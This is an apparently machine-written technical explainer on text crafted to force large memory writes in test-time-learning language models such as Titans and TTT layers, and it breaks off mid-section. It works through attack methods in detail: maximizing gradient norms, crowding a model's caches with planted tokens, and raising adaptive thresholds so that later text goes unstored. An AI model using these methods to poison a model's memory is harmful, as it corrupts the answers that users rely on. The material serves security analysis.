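# Inputs crafted to force large memory writes in models that learn at inference time

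## How a neural memory writes what it reads

A sequence model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The Transformer, the standard design, keeps a numerical record of every earlier token and compares the current token with all of them, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent models compress the past into a state of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail. In a newer family of recurrent models, the state is itself a small neural network, called a *neural memory*, and the model stores what it reads by training that network a little on each stretch of text. Most later designs follow the pattern of two early ones. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced TTT (test-time training) layers. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and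 Mirrokni, 2025) then presented a Google Research architecture with a more elaborate update rule.

Both designs change the memory more when the incoming text fits it badly. Anyone who writes part of that text therefore has some influence over the memory's weights, and could try to make the change as large as possible. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have optimized text against a Titans-style memory, so how well this would work, and what anyone would gain from it, must mostly be inferred from the update rules and from measurements on related architectures.

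### The inner loop and the outer loop

These models learn through two training processes, one nested in the other. The *outer loop* is ordinary training before deployment, in which the developer runs the whole model over a large body of text and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts the next token better. The *inner loop* runs whenever the model reads, including after deployment, and changes only the memory's weights. A gradient gives, for every adjustable number, the direction and rate at which a loss rises. Sun and colleagues distinguish the loops by whether the gradient is taken with respect to the memory's weights, as in the inner loop, or the parameters of the rest of the network, as in the outer loop.

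During training, the outer loop differentiates through the inner loop, so it shapes how the memory will later learn: which features of a token go into the memory, how large a step the memory takes, and which weights it starts from. All of that stays fixed after deployment. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Titans, describes everything outside the memory as hyperparameters of the inner loop, meaning settings that the inner loop uses but never changes.

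### Keys, values and the associative loss

A token reaches the memory layer as a vector x. Two matrices, W_K and W_V, turn it into two further vectors:

k = xW_K (the key), v = xW_V (the value)

The key serves as a label and the value as the content filed under it. The memory M is a function that takes a key and returns a vector, and the inner loop trains it to return the right value for each key. The *associative loss* measures how far off it is:

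ℓ = ||M(k) − v||²

The loss is the squared distance between what the memory, M, returns for the key and what it should return. To read from the memory, the model projects the current token with a third matrix, W_Q, and passes the result through M without changing any weights.

The key and value come from the same token, so the loss doesn't compare the text with any outside standard. True and false sentences both produce key–value pairs, and a large loss means only that the memory currently returns something far from v for k.

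By the time a token reaches the memory, earlier layers have mixed in information from its neighbours, so x does not represent that word alone. In the Titans variant called "memory as a context", an attention module first combines the current segment of text with what the memory returned for it, and the model then writes the module's output to memory. An attacker can choose tokens but cannot directly set the keys and values, which the model derives from those tokens through a long, fixed computation. Behrouz and colleagues also rescale every key to length 1, so an attacker cannot enlarge a write by making the key longer.

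### The Titans update, built up in steps

The simplest rule is one step of gradient descent per token:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the associative loss with respect to the memory's weights, and θₜ is the step size. The rule adjusts the memory so that it would return something closer to v the next time it received the same key. Titans calls the gradient *surprise*, a word other papers use for several different quantities. The *write size* is the norm, or vector length, of the resulting change to the weights.

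Suppose a memory consists of a single number m, which starts at 0, and a token arrives with key 1 and value 2. The loss is 4 and the gradient is −4, so with a step size of 0.1 the memory moves to 0.4. When the same token arrives again, the gradient is −3.2 and the memory moves to 0.72. Each repetition makes the token less surprising, so the next copy changes the memory less.

For a memory that is a matrix, the step has a compact form. With a factor of ½ in front of the loss, as in *Federated Nested Learning* (2026), a gradient step of size η gives

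Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + η(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

This is the delta rule, which dates from the 1960s. The memory computes its error on the current key and adds a correction proportional to that error. DeltaNet, a family of simpler recurrent layers, uses the same rule, so results about DeltaNet-type layers are somewhat relevant to Titans.

Titans then adds momentum:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ), Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Momentum adds part of the previous change to the next one. Behrouz and colleagues introduced it because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, and the memory would then miss what followed. In the toy memory, with ηₜ = 0.5, the second copy of the token adds 0.52, compared with 0.32 without momentum.

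The last ingredient is a forgetting factor αₜ between 0 and 1:

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The forgetting rate αₜ sets how much the layer shrinks its old weights before each write, so that a memory of fixed size does not fill up over a long text. The layer keeps all of its old content at αₜ = 0 and erases it at αₜ = 1. With αₜ = 0.1, the toy memory is at 0.88 after the second token.

Suppose a third token now arrives with key 1 and value 0.88, which the memory already returns exactly. Its gradient is zero, but momentum adds 0.26 and forgetting subtracts 0.088, so the memory ends at about 1.05. Earlier tokens can therefore still change the memory when the current token has no surprise of its own. If a planted passage produces large gradients at its end, momentum continues part of that change while the model reads the benign text that follows, unless the momentum factor drops. That factor depends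 on the incoming token, and the Titans design allows it to fall towards zero when the context changes.

A developer who removed momentum or the forgetting factor to guard against hostile text would also make the model worse in ordinary use. When Behrouz and colleagues removed momentum from their memory module, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lower being better) rose from 27.01 to 28.98, and accuracy on a long-context task fell from 92.68% to 87.12%. Without the forgetting factor, the figures were 29.04 and 85.60%.

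### The step gate

TTT layers use the plain gradient step, without momentum or forgetting, and put their effort into the step size. Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of memory, TTT-Linear, whose core is a single matrix, and TTT-MLP, whose core is a two-layer network. In both, the step size is a function of the token:

η(x) = η_base · σ(θ_lr · x)

The outer loop trains the vector θ_lr. The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant η_base sets the maximum step size, which is 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP. (The two papers use the same letters differently. In Titans, θₜ is the step size and ηₜ is the momentum factor, while Sun and colleagues write η for the step size and θ for anything the outer loop trains.) Making the step size learnable lowered the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model from 12.35 to 11.99.

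As Sun and colleagues point out, η(x) also works as a gate on the gradient, so it is called the *step gate* here. The write size of a token is the product of the step gate and the norm of the gradient, both of which depend on the text. A token that fits the memory very badly still writes almost nothing if the outer loop has trained the gate to stay near zero for tokens of that kind. To force a large write, an attacker therefore has to find text that makes both large. The ceiling limits the step gate but not the gradient.

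In Titans, the step size θₜ also depends on the token, but Behrouz and colleagues give no formula or upper limit for it in the main text.

### Writing in chunks

Applying the update rules one token at a time is slow, because each gradient depends on the memory left by the previous token, and graphics processors are fast only when they can do many operations at once. Both designs therefore split the text into chunks and compute each token's gradient from the memory as it stood at the start of the chunk. The layer still adds up the resulting changes token by token, so a token late in the chunk can read what an earlier one wrote, but its gradient doesn't depend on those writes.

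Sun and colleagues used chunks of 16 tokens in all their experiments. Smaller chunks improve text prediction but slow the model down. Reducing the chunk size from the whole sequence of 2,048 tokens to 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest single gain in their comparison. Later work has mostly moved towards bigger chunks for speed. Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, a study from ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used chunks of 256 tokens.

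Chunking also weakens the tendency of repetition to reduce surprise. Suppose the one-number memory, with the plain gradient step, reads the same token sixteen times. If the layer handles the copies one at a time, m climbs towards 2 and reaches 1.94. If it computes all sixteen gradients at m = 0, each copy adds 0.4 and m ends at 6.4, so the memory returns something further from the value than it did at the start. A trained model should rarely do this on ordinary text, since the outer loop sets the step gate with the chunks already in place, and real TTT memories contain a normalization layer that the toy lacks. But a crafted passage might still exploit chunking, because the layer does not shrink a token's write when the same token appeared earlier in the chunk.

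### How long the memory lasts, and who can write to it

Every sequence starts from the same memory. In TTT layers, the outer loop learns one set of starting weights, and each new text updates the weights from that point. Behrouz and colleagues note in the ATLAS paper that what the memory learns typically does not carry over to a new context once the memory is cleared, so they prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test time training". More recent work keeps this arrangement. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), for instance, each sequence has its own memory and the rest of the model does not change during inference.

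In *Titans + MIRAS*, Google's announcement for a general audience, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) write that highly surprising input gets priority for "permanent storage" in the long-term memory. Going by the research papers, "permanent" must mean for the rest of the current context. That can still be a long time, since Google claims that Titans handles contexts of more than two million tokens, or well over a million English words.

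The attacker controls a stretch of the text that the model will read, such as a page in a long document, a website that a search tool fetches or a message in a chat, but not the outer loop, the starting weights or the rest of the text. If someone asks a model to read a 300-page report and then answer questions about it, a planted page can change the memory that the model uses for the remaining pages and for its answers. In the published designs, the page cannot affect the next user, who starts from fresh weights. The update rules would, however, allow a developer to save the weights at the end of one session and load them at the start of the next, and a planted passage could then affect later sessions.

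Security researchers already know how such text gets in. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a paper on protecting the stored memories of AI agents, describes "indirect injection", in which an agent processes hostile material from a tool or a web page and then stores the result as trusted memory. Those memories are database records that persist between sessions, and a defender can open them and trace where each one came from. A neural memory, by contrast, normally disappears with the sequence, and it has no separate entries to inspect because all the writes change the same weights.

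A *white-box* attacker can read the model's weights and gradients, and so can compute how large a memory write a passage would cause before planting it. A *black-box* attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to infer from them what the memory did.

### How far these designs have got

Titans remains a research architecture, and Google's December 2025 announcement names no product that uses it. The paper covers models of 170 to 760 million parameters, far smaller than commercial systems, and its authors wrote that they meant to release their code "soon". The Decoder's *Google outlines MIRAS and Titans, a possible path toward continuously learning AI* repeats that expectation in its original report of January 2025. In October 2025, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, still found no public code or official implementation. They rebuilt the model from the paper's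 description, filling in ambiguous details themselves, and got mixed results. On a word-prediction task, the memory raised accuracy from 5.23% to 5.51%, while an ordinary baseline reached 5.58%. When they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn, performance hardly changed. The model was small and the texts were short, but the result is a reason not to assume that any change to the memory will show in the output.

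TTT layers are easier to study because Sun and colleagues, who trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues have both released their code. Tang and colleagues trained models of 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and these performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule layer with a forgetting factor. They also found that deeper memories tended to do worse because their activations grew too large, whereas deeper memories did better in the Titans experiments. The field has not settled on how to design a neural memory. In-Place TTT, which *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) discusses as its closest predecessor, has no separate memory module and rewrites some of the model's existing weights as it reads. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), from October, all layers write to one shared memory, so each layer can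 read what the others have written.

The closest widely released relative of Titans has a linear memory. According to Hugging Face's article *Qwen3.5*, the 397-billion-parameter version of that Chinese open-weight model uses about three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer. Each Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a matrix and corrects it on every token using the matrix's own error, which amounts to a gradient step on the associative loss with forgetting added. The layer has no deep network and no momentum, but a white-box attacker could still use it to test error-driven writes on a large model without waiting for Google to release Titans.

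## What counts as surprise, and what counts as a decision to write

Papers on neural memories use "surprise" for at least three quantities, and a passage that scores high on one can score zero on another. Some papers also don't clearly distinguish a layer that scales every write from one that writes only some tokens. Both distinctions affect what an attacker would have to do. Text that produces a large gradient need not look unusual to a reader, and a layer that writes only some tokens allows a kind of interference that cannot happen directly under the Titans rule.

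### Surprisal, loss and gradient

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the next token. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprisal of 9.2, and one with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 0.7. The probability comes from the whole model, and a neural memory is only one contributor to it.

The *associative loss* is the memory's squared error on the current token, and it doesn't involve probabilities or the next token. In Titans, *surprise* is the gradient of that loss. This gradient has one entry for each weight in the memory, so "high surprise" has to mean a gradient with a large norm.

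Neuroscientists have the same trouble with the word. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 mathematical definitions and group them by what they measure. Some measure a mismatch between a prediction and an observation, while others measure how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) gives a standard formula for each:

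Shannon surprise = −ln Z(X), Bayesian surprise = D_KL[πₙ || πₙ₊₁]

Z(X) is the probability of the observation X under the observer's current beliefs, and D_KL measures how much the beliefs before the observation, πₙ, differ from the beliefs after it, πₙ₊₁. Someone who knows that a lottery is fair finds each winning number very improbable, so the Shannon surprise is high. But the number doesn't change their beliefs about how the lottery works, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

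Surprisal is another name for Shannon surprise. The associative loss also measures a mismatch, but as a squared error instead of a log-probability. Write size is closer to Bayesian surprise because it measures a change in the learner. The analogy is loose, though, since a memory's weights are not beliefs with probabilities.

### The gradient in the Titans paper

Behrouz and colleagues introduce their surprise metric as the model's "gradient with respect to the input", but their update rule uses the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. The rule subtracts the gradient from those weights, so the gradient must have one entry per weight, whereas a gradient with respect to the input has one entry per component of the token's vector. For a linear memory, the gradient derived in the paper is a matrix of the same shape as the memory. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity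 and Metacognition*, also describes the Titans update as using the gradient with respect to the input.

The one-number memory from the previous section shows how much the two gradients can differ. Each token is a single number x, with key x and value 2x, so the loss is (m − 2)²x². At m = 0 and x = 1, the loss is 4. The gradient with respect to m is −4, so the layer raises m. The gradient with respect to x is 8, which means only that a larger x would increase the loss. When m reaches 1.9, the two gradients are −0.2 and 0.02.

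A white-box attacker would try to maximize the norm of the gradient with respect to the memory, and would differentiate that norm with respect to the input to find which changes to the text would increase it.

### A rare word and a contradiction

Suppose the one-number memory is m = 2, so it returns 2 for the key 1. A rare word then arrives with key 1 and value 2, and the language model had given it a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its surprisal is 9.2, but the loss and the gradient are both zero because the memory already returns the right value. The next word is a common one with key 1 and value −2, and the model had given it a probability of 1 in 2. Its surprisal is only 0.7, but the loss is 16 and the gradient is 8. With a step size of 0.1, the plain update moves the memory from 2 to 1.2.

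The rare word might be an obscure surname that recurs in a long report. A language model may be unable to predict which sentence will mention it next, even when the memory needs no update for that name. The contradiction might be a payment date that the report has given several times as Monday and now gives as Tuesday. "Tuesday" is an ordinary word in that position, but its key may be close to the earlier keys while its value differs.

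Whether this happens depends on the trained projections. A contradiction between two sentences produces a large loss only if the token's vector carries enough of the sentence for the keys to match and the values to conflict. On most ordinary text, the three quantities probably rise and fall together. Sim (2025) noticed in *When to Ponder* that passages with a high associative loss tended to be those where the underlying language model was uncertain, but left measuring the relation to later work.

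Google's December 2025 announcement uses all three meanings of surprise. Behrouz and colleagues first describe surprise as a large difference between what the model remembers and the new input, which is the associative loss. They then equate surprise with the gradient, and later explain perplexity as a measure of how surprised a language model is by a text, which is surprisal. Their examples are the word "cat" when the memory already expects an animal, and a banana peel in the middle of a financial report. These are easiest to read as low and high surprisal. But under the update rule, an expected word can still cause a large write if its value doesn't match what the memory returns.

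### How well the loss tracks useful information

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found several results that don't fit the usual reading of a high associative loss, which is that the memory lacks something and should store it. When they let trained models take more gradient steps per update, the inner loss usually fell, but the models got worse at their tasks. They also retrained models with the sign of the inner update reversed, so that every write made the memory fit its key–value pairs less well. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19.

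Their explanation is that the layer works as a form of linear attention, which keeps a running sum of products of keys and values. In their derivation, each token's "value" is the gradient of the loss with respect to the memory's output, multiplied by minus the step size. If the model is trained with the sign reversed, its other parameters can adapt. Their language model used an inner product as its inner loss, while Titans uses squared distance, so the result may not fully carry over to Titans.

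However, in *GradMem* (2026), where a model writes a context into memory by repeated gradient steps, the inner loss correlated strongly with exact recall, and extra steps at inference improved accuracy. The task was to retrieve key–value pairs, which requires only a faithful copy.

This dispute matters if an attacker wants the model to recall a particular planted fact, but not if the attacker only wants to change the memory, because a large gradient makes a large addition to the state under either account.

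It also matters for designers who use the loss to choose what to store. Sim added a TTT layer to GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and compared the loss on each chunk of Python code with the benefit of updating on that chunk. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.84 across model sizes. A rule based on the loss agreed 57–60% of the time with a greedy oracle that picked the chunks with the largest measured benefit, against about 52% for random choice. With this rule, the models' prediction loss was only 1–3% lower than with random skipping, though the gap reached 16% on programming languages absent from training. So even without crafted inputs, plenty of text has a high loss but isn't worth storing.

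### Scaling a write and skipping a write

A *soft gate* multiplies every write by a number, which may be close to zero. A *hard gate* stores a token only if its score passes a threshold. The model's published update rule has no threshold, so every token goes through the update, and even one with no surprise of its own still triggers forgetting and carries momentum forward. In the announcement, however, Behrouz and colleagues describe what would be a hard gate. They write that the model can "safely skip" memorizing an expected word and that it updates its long-term memory "only with the most novel and context-breaking information".

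The Titans variant that treats memory as a context comes a little closer to what the announcement describes. According to Behrouz and colleagues, its attention module helps the memory store only useful information from the current segment. But this module changes the vectors that go into the memory, and the update still runs on all of them. Small writes can also accumulate. If 1,000 unremarkable tokens each move the weights by 0.01 in roughly the same direction, the total change is about 10, as much as a single very surprising token might cause.

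Under a soft gate, a planted token adds its write to those of other tokens. It can damage what the memory already holds and change the error that later tokens produce, but it doesn't directly prevent any other token from being written. The attacker gains from every increase in the gradient. Under a hard gate, a planted token only needs to pass the threshold, and scoring far above it may bring no further benefit. But if the threshold depends on the other tokens, the attacker can try to prevent them from being written.

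### SR-TTT, a hard gate with a moving threshold

*SR-TTT* (Swamynathan, 2026) is a TTT model with a hard gate of this kind. TTT layers tend to lose exact details, such as an identification number mentioned once, because later tokens overwrite them. SR-TTT adds a small cache that keeps exact keys and values for selected tokens, while the TTT memory compresses the text as usual. Although the name stands for "surprisal-aware residual test-time training", the model scores tokens by associative loss, not surprisal.

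The gate keeps a running estimate of the 95th percentile of recent losses, smoothed with an exponential moving average, and sends a token to the cache if its loss is above that estimate. There is a further condition: the mean loss of the surrounding chunk must exceed 0.8 times the threshold. This makes it hard for a short surprising string to get in alone. Suppose a chunk has 64 tokens, ordinary tokens have a loss of 1, and the threshold is 2. An eight-token string would then need an average loss above 5.8 to lift the whole chunk over the bar, although each of its tokens would pass the first test at anything above 2. A planted passage that filled the chunk would need an average of only 1.6. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

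The cache holds a fixed number of entries and evicts them by priority. Swamynathan warns that under a very large volume of text it would start to work like a queue, evicting the oldest entries first, and could lose important items from early in the text. An attacker could push an item out of such a cache by planting a long enough run of tokens that pass the gate, without having to prevent the item from being stored in the first place.

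SR-TTT is useful here mainly because it fully specifies a hard gate. Its experiments included no hostile text, and its model had only 15.8 million parameters and trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Swamynathan leaves open whether the same thresholds would work for models with billions of parameters.

### Crowding out under a relative threshold

No one appears to have measured how a relative threshold responds to hostile text, but the effect can be calculated for an idealized case. Suppose a gate stores the 5% of tokens with the highest loss. In a document of 1,000 ordinary tokens, it stores 50, including one that holds a fact a user will ask about later. An attacker then adds 60 tokens, each with a higher loss than any of the ordinary ones. The gate now stores 53 of the 1,060 tokens, all of them the attacker's. The fact is no longer stored, even though its loss hasn't changed.

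If the gate stores a share p of all tokens and the document has n ordinary ones, the attacker needs about pn/(1 − p) planted tokens to fill every place. For p = 0.05, that is 5.3% of the length of the ordinary text, or 53 tokens in the example and about 5,300 in a document of 100,000 ordinary tokens. Fewer planted tokens fill only some of the places. With 20 in the example, the gate stores 51 tokens, 31 of them ordinary.

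The example assumes that the planted tokens keep their high losses. A repeated phrase would soon stop being surprising, so the attacker needs text that stays hard for the model to fit.

A moving average changes the result because the gate compares each arriving token with a threshold that lags behind the text. Suppose the 95th percentile is 2 in ordinary chunks and 10 in planted ones, and each new chunk has a weight of 0.1 in the average. The threshold is still 2 when the first planted chunk arrives, so nearly all of its tokens pass instead of about 5%. After five planted chunks, the threshold has risen to about 5.3. When ordinary text resumes, the threshold falls slowly, and a token with a loss of 3, which would normally pass, fails for the next twelve chunks. Text before the planted passage has already gone through the gate and loses its place only if the cache fills up and evicts it. The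 text just after the planted passage is therefore the most exposed.

Sim's gate offers a case with published constants. It decides for each chunk of 512 tokens whether to update the memory at all, and aims to update on half of them. After each decision it adjusts the threshold τ according to r, a moving average of the share of chunks that passed:

rₜ₊₁ = 0.9rₜ + 0.1dₜ, τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + 0.1(rₜ − 0.5)|τₜ|

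Here dₜ is 1 if the chunk passed and 0 if it didn't. Suppose r starts at 0.5 and an attacker plants 20 consecutive chunks, about 10,000 tokens, whose losses always exceed the threshold. After these chunks, the threshold is 1.7 times its original value. It rises for six more chunks, because r is still above 0.5, and reaches about twice the original. If every ordinary chunk that follows has a loss equal to the original threshold, the gate skips 29 in a row, or roughly 15,000 tokens. Real chunks with unusually high losses would still pass, but this kind of controller keeps the long-run rate of updates steady by withholding updates from whatever follows a burst.

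Normalizing the score has a similar weakness. In *AURA* (2026), a memory for robot control, a small trained network decides at each time step whether to write. One of the network's inputs is the inner loss normalized by its running mean and standard deviation. Training discourages the network from writing at more than 15% of steps. Suppose ordinary losses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An important item with a loss of 3 is then four standard deviations above the mean. Adding 60 items with a loss of 6 to 1,000 ordinary ones raises the mean to 1.28 and the standard deviation to 1.25, so the same item is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. How much this would change the decision depends on the trained network and its other inputs.

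A fixed threshold avoids the problem. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026), on detecting anomalies in time series, selects data to learn from using a threshold set at the 95th percentile of validation scores and kept fixed during testing. Mouchon also calibrates a threshold in advance, and takes the score from a separate predictor whose error is high on unfamiliar images. Storing only high-scoring examples there halved the number stored and left retention of old image classes about the same, at 84.2% compared with 83.7%. Hostile inputs could not raise either threshold, but the thresholds alone would not limit how many of those inputs got through.

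Designers still have practical reasons to prefer a moving threshold. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), another robotics paper, explains that difficulty varies within and between episodes, so a fixed threshold allows too many updates in easy stretches and almost none in hard ones. The method instead sets its threshold at a percentile of the values in a recent window. It also scores the variance of the robot's actions rather than the size of its prediction error, because a large error can come from a faulty action as well as a faulty prediction.

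### Fixed budgets

Some designs fix the total amount of writing in advance and use scores to decide how to distribute it. In *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a fixed number of gradient steps per document and allocate them among chunks of 1,024 tokens. The memory is a set of small adapter matrices attached to an ordinary Transformer, and the steps reduce next-token loss rather than an associative loss.

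A chunk's score is the average of

|log P(token | all earlier text) − log P(token | last 512 tokens)|

so it is high where distant context changes the prediction, whether for better or worse. Random characters have very high surprisal but should score close to zero, since neither context helps to predict them. A passage copied from much earlier in the document should do the opposite: with the full context it is easy to predict, so its surprisal is low, but its score is high. An attacker aiming at this system would therefore have no use for gibberish.

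Every chunk gets a minimum number of steps, one by default, and a softmax over the scores divides the rest. Suppose there are ten chunks and 32 steps, nine chunks score 1, and a planted chunk scores 4. Under the published formula, the planted chunk gets 16 steps and the others get one or two each. The minimum keeps the other chunks from getting nothing, and it also helps when there is no attacker. When Mei and colleagues removed it, the score on a task that requires combining evidence from several places fell from 27.0 to 15.0, because the model fitted itself to one high-scoring region.

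However, the protection depends on the budget. If there are fewer steps than chunks, the published fallback gives one step to each of the highest-scoring chunks and none to the rest. With eight steps, the smaller budget tested, this happens in any document longer than about 8,200 tokens. Eight planted chunks with the highest scores would then take the entire budget.

Competition can extend beyond a single text. In *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026), the gate selects the highest surprise values in each sequence, then sets one smoothed threshold from all the sequences in the batch. These writes happen during training steps, but if a deployed service pooled its users' texts in the same way, one user's passage could raise the threshold for the others.

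*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) combines both kinds of gate and is the clearest case of a cache worth attacking. Its model is a Gated DeltaNet, in which every token updates a matrix memory in proportion to a soft gate. Each layer also keeps exact copies of the 64 tokens that have changed the matrix most so far. When keys have length 1, the write size is β||e||, the step gate β times the length of the error e. The layer already computes this product, and Cui uses it to score tokens for the cache.

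Cui's comparison of scores shows that a large error and a large write differ in practice as well as in theory. In a model of 46 million parameters, Cui placed a number early in a text of about 4,000 tokens and measured how accurately the model could complete it later. Accuracy was 0.67 when the cache kept the tokens with the largest writes, but only 0.22 when it kept those with the largest errors. Accuracy without a cache was 0.55, so keeping the tokens with the largest errors was worse than using no cache.

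In a 340-million-parameter version, the cache raised recall of a single hidden item in a 32,000-token text from 0.14 to 0.58, while a cache of the most recent tokens reached 0.24. The stored copies clearly help this model, so displacing them with planted text would reduce its recall. The cache size is fixed regardless of document length, and a token's score doesn't change after the layer has written it. Under Cui's rule, 64 planted tokens with larger writes than any others would fill a layer's cache and stay there until still larger writes arrived. The attacker would have to achieve this separately in each of the 24 layers, which compute different keys, values and step gates from the same text.

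## Maximizing the loss or the gradient

To fill a cache like Cui's, or to change the memory itself, an attacker needs text that causes large writes. For a single token, the attacker's objective is to maximize

write size = θ · ||∇ℓ(M; x)||

where θ is the step gate and the bars stand for the norm. In Titans, the forgetting rate depends on the token as well, and text that pushed this rate towards 1 would change the weights a great deal without any surprise. That would erase the memory's content, though, and put nothing in its place.

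### A single write to a linear memory

The gradient is easiest to work out for a memory that is a single matrix M. Let e = Mk − v be the memory's error, so that the loss is the sum of the squared entries of e. A small increase in the weight in row i and column j raises eᵢ at the rate kⱼ, and so raises the loss at the rate 2eᵢkⱼ. Collecting these rates for all the weights gives

∇ℓ = 2(Mk − v)kᵀ, ||∇ℓ|| = 2||Mk − v|| · ||k||

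The norm takes this simple form because the squared entries add up to 4||e||²||k||². (With a factor of ½ in front of the loss, the 2 disappears.)

Titans rescales every key to length 1, so the gradient norm is 2||Mk − v||, or 2√ℓ. The text that maximizes the loss therefore also maximizes the gradient norm, but a loss 100 times as large produces a gradient norm only 10 times as large.

Suppose a memory with two inputs and two outputs starts as the identity matrix, M = I, so it returns every key unchanged. A token arrives with key (1, 0), and the step gate is 0.1. If the value is (0.9, 0), the error is (0.1, 0) and the loss is 0.01. The gradient's only non-zero entry is 0.2, in the top-left corner, so the write lowers the top-left weight by 0.02, from 1 to 0.98. If the value is (−1, 0), the error is (2, 0), the loss is 4, and the same weight falls by 0.4, to 0.6. The contradictory value has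 400 times the loss of the mild one and causes a write 20 times as large.

After the larger write, the memory returns (0.6, 0) for the key (1, 0), which is still closer to the old content than to the new value. It returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1), as before, because a write to a linear memory changes what a query returns only to the extent that the query overlaps with the written key. A query of (0.6, 0.8) would now return (0.36, 0.8).

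Among values of length 1, (−1, 0) causes the largest write. In general, the worst value points directly away from what the memory returns for the key, and if values can be no longer than R, the largest possible error is ||Mk|| + R. An attacker can therefore also increase the error with a longer value, or with a key for which the memory returns a longer vector. Behrouz and colleagues describe normalizing queries and keys but mention no such step for values. In the toy memory, a value of (−9, 0) produces an error of 10, and a single write changes the weight from 1 to −1.

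The step gate can reverse which of two tokens causes the larger write. If the gate were 0.1 for the mild token but only 0.004 for the contradictory one, their writes would be 0.02 and 0.016.

The total change a passage makes to the memory depends on the directions of its writes as well as their sizes. In a large memory, sixteen writes of 0.4 amount to 6.4 if they all change the weights in the same direction, 1.6 if their directions are at right angles, and zero if they cancel in pairs. An attacker who wants to move the memory as far as possible has to maximize the norm of the combined change, which can differ greatly from the sum of their sizes when writes repeat or alternate.

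### Deeper memories and normalized outputs

The match between loss and gradient breaks down once the memory has more than one layer. A two-layer memory first turns the key into a hidden vector h = φ(W₁k), where φ is a fixed non-linear function, and then returns W₂h. Its gradient has two parts:

||∇ℓ for W₂|| = 2||e|| · ||h||

||∇ℓ for W₁|| = 2||φ′(W₁k) ⊙ W₂ᵀe|| · ||k||

Here φ′ is the slope of φ at each hidden unit, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Rescaling the key to length 1 fixes ||k|| but not ||h||, so two tokens with the same error can cause different writes. The second part also depends on the direction of the error, since W₂ᵀ may lengthen some errors and shrink others.

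The smallest memory of this kind has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and returns b · max(0, ak) for a key k. A token with key −1 and value 5 has a loss of 25, but the hidden unit outputs zero. Small changes to either weight don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and the layer writes nothing. A token with key 1 and value 0 has a loss of only 1, but its gradient has norm 2.8. A real memory has many hidden units, which would rarely all be inactive at once. Still, an attacker who maximized the loss could waste effort on text that the memory fits very badly but that barely changes its weights.

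In the TTT models that researchers can actually download, even a memory with a single matrix departs from the simple formula. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, derived the gradient that the released code computes. The layer passes the memory's raw output z through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, and then applies a trained scale γ and offset. It compares the result, y, with a target v′ equal to the value minus the key. With a factor of ½ in the loss, the gradient with respect to the raw output is

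g = (1/s) · P[γ ⊙ (y − v′)]

The operator P removes the part of a vector that is the same in every entry and the part proportional to the normalized output. For a linear memory, the gradient with respect to the weights is then gkᵀ.

Suppose the normalized output is (1, −1, 1, −1), with γ equal to 1, no offset and s = 1. A target of (−5, 5, −5, 5) points in the opposite direction and gives a loss of 72, but the gradient is zero. LayerNorm fixes the length of the output, so the output is already as far from this target as it can be, and a slight change in its direction does not change the loss to first order. A target of (1, 1, −1, −1), at right angles to the output, gives a loss of 4 and a gradient of norm 2. The direct contradiction that produced the largest write in the toy memory therefore produces none here. In trained models γ varies between entries, so the gradient for an opposite target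 is not exactly zero.

Because the gradient is divided by s, an attacker can also enlarge the write by choosing text that makes s small. If the raw output had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the gradient would be ten times as large for the same loss. The released code adds 10⁻⁶ to the variance, which keeps s from falling below 0.001. Nobody has reported how small s gets on ordinary text or on text chosen to reduce it.

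Hu also measured how much the memory's existing content contributes to the gradient in three released models, using the text of *War and Peace*. On average, the part of g that comes from the memory's own prediction had a norm 25–32% as large as that of g. These figures are not shares of a total, because the parts can partly cancel. Most of the gradient came from the target, although that part also depends on the memory through s and P. For these models, the content of the planted text probably matters more to the write size than how sharply it contradicts what came before. An attacker would do better to maximize the gradient that the code computes than to look for contradictions.

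### An objective that ignores stored content

Some models drop the squared error altogether and train the memory on a dot product:

ℓ = −v · (Mk), ∇ℓ = −vkᵀ

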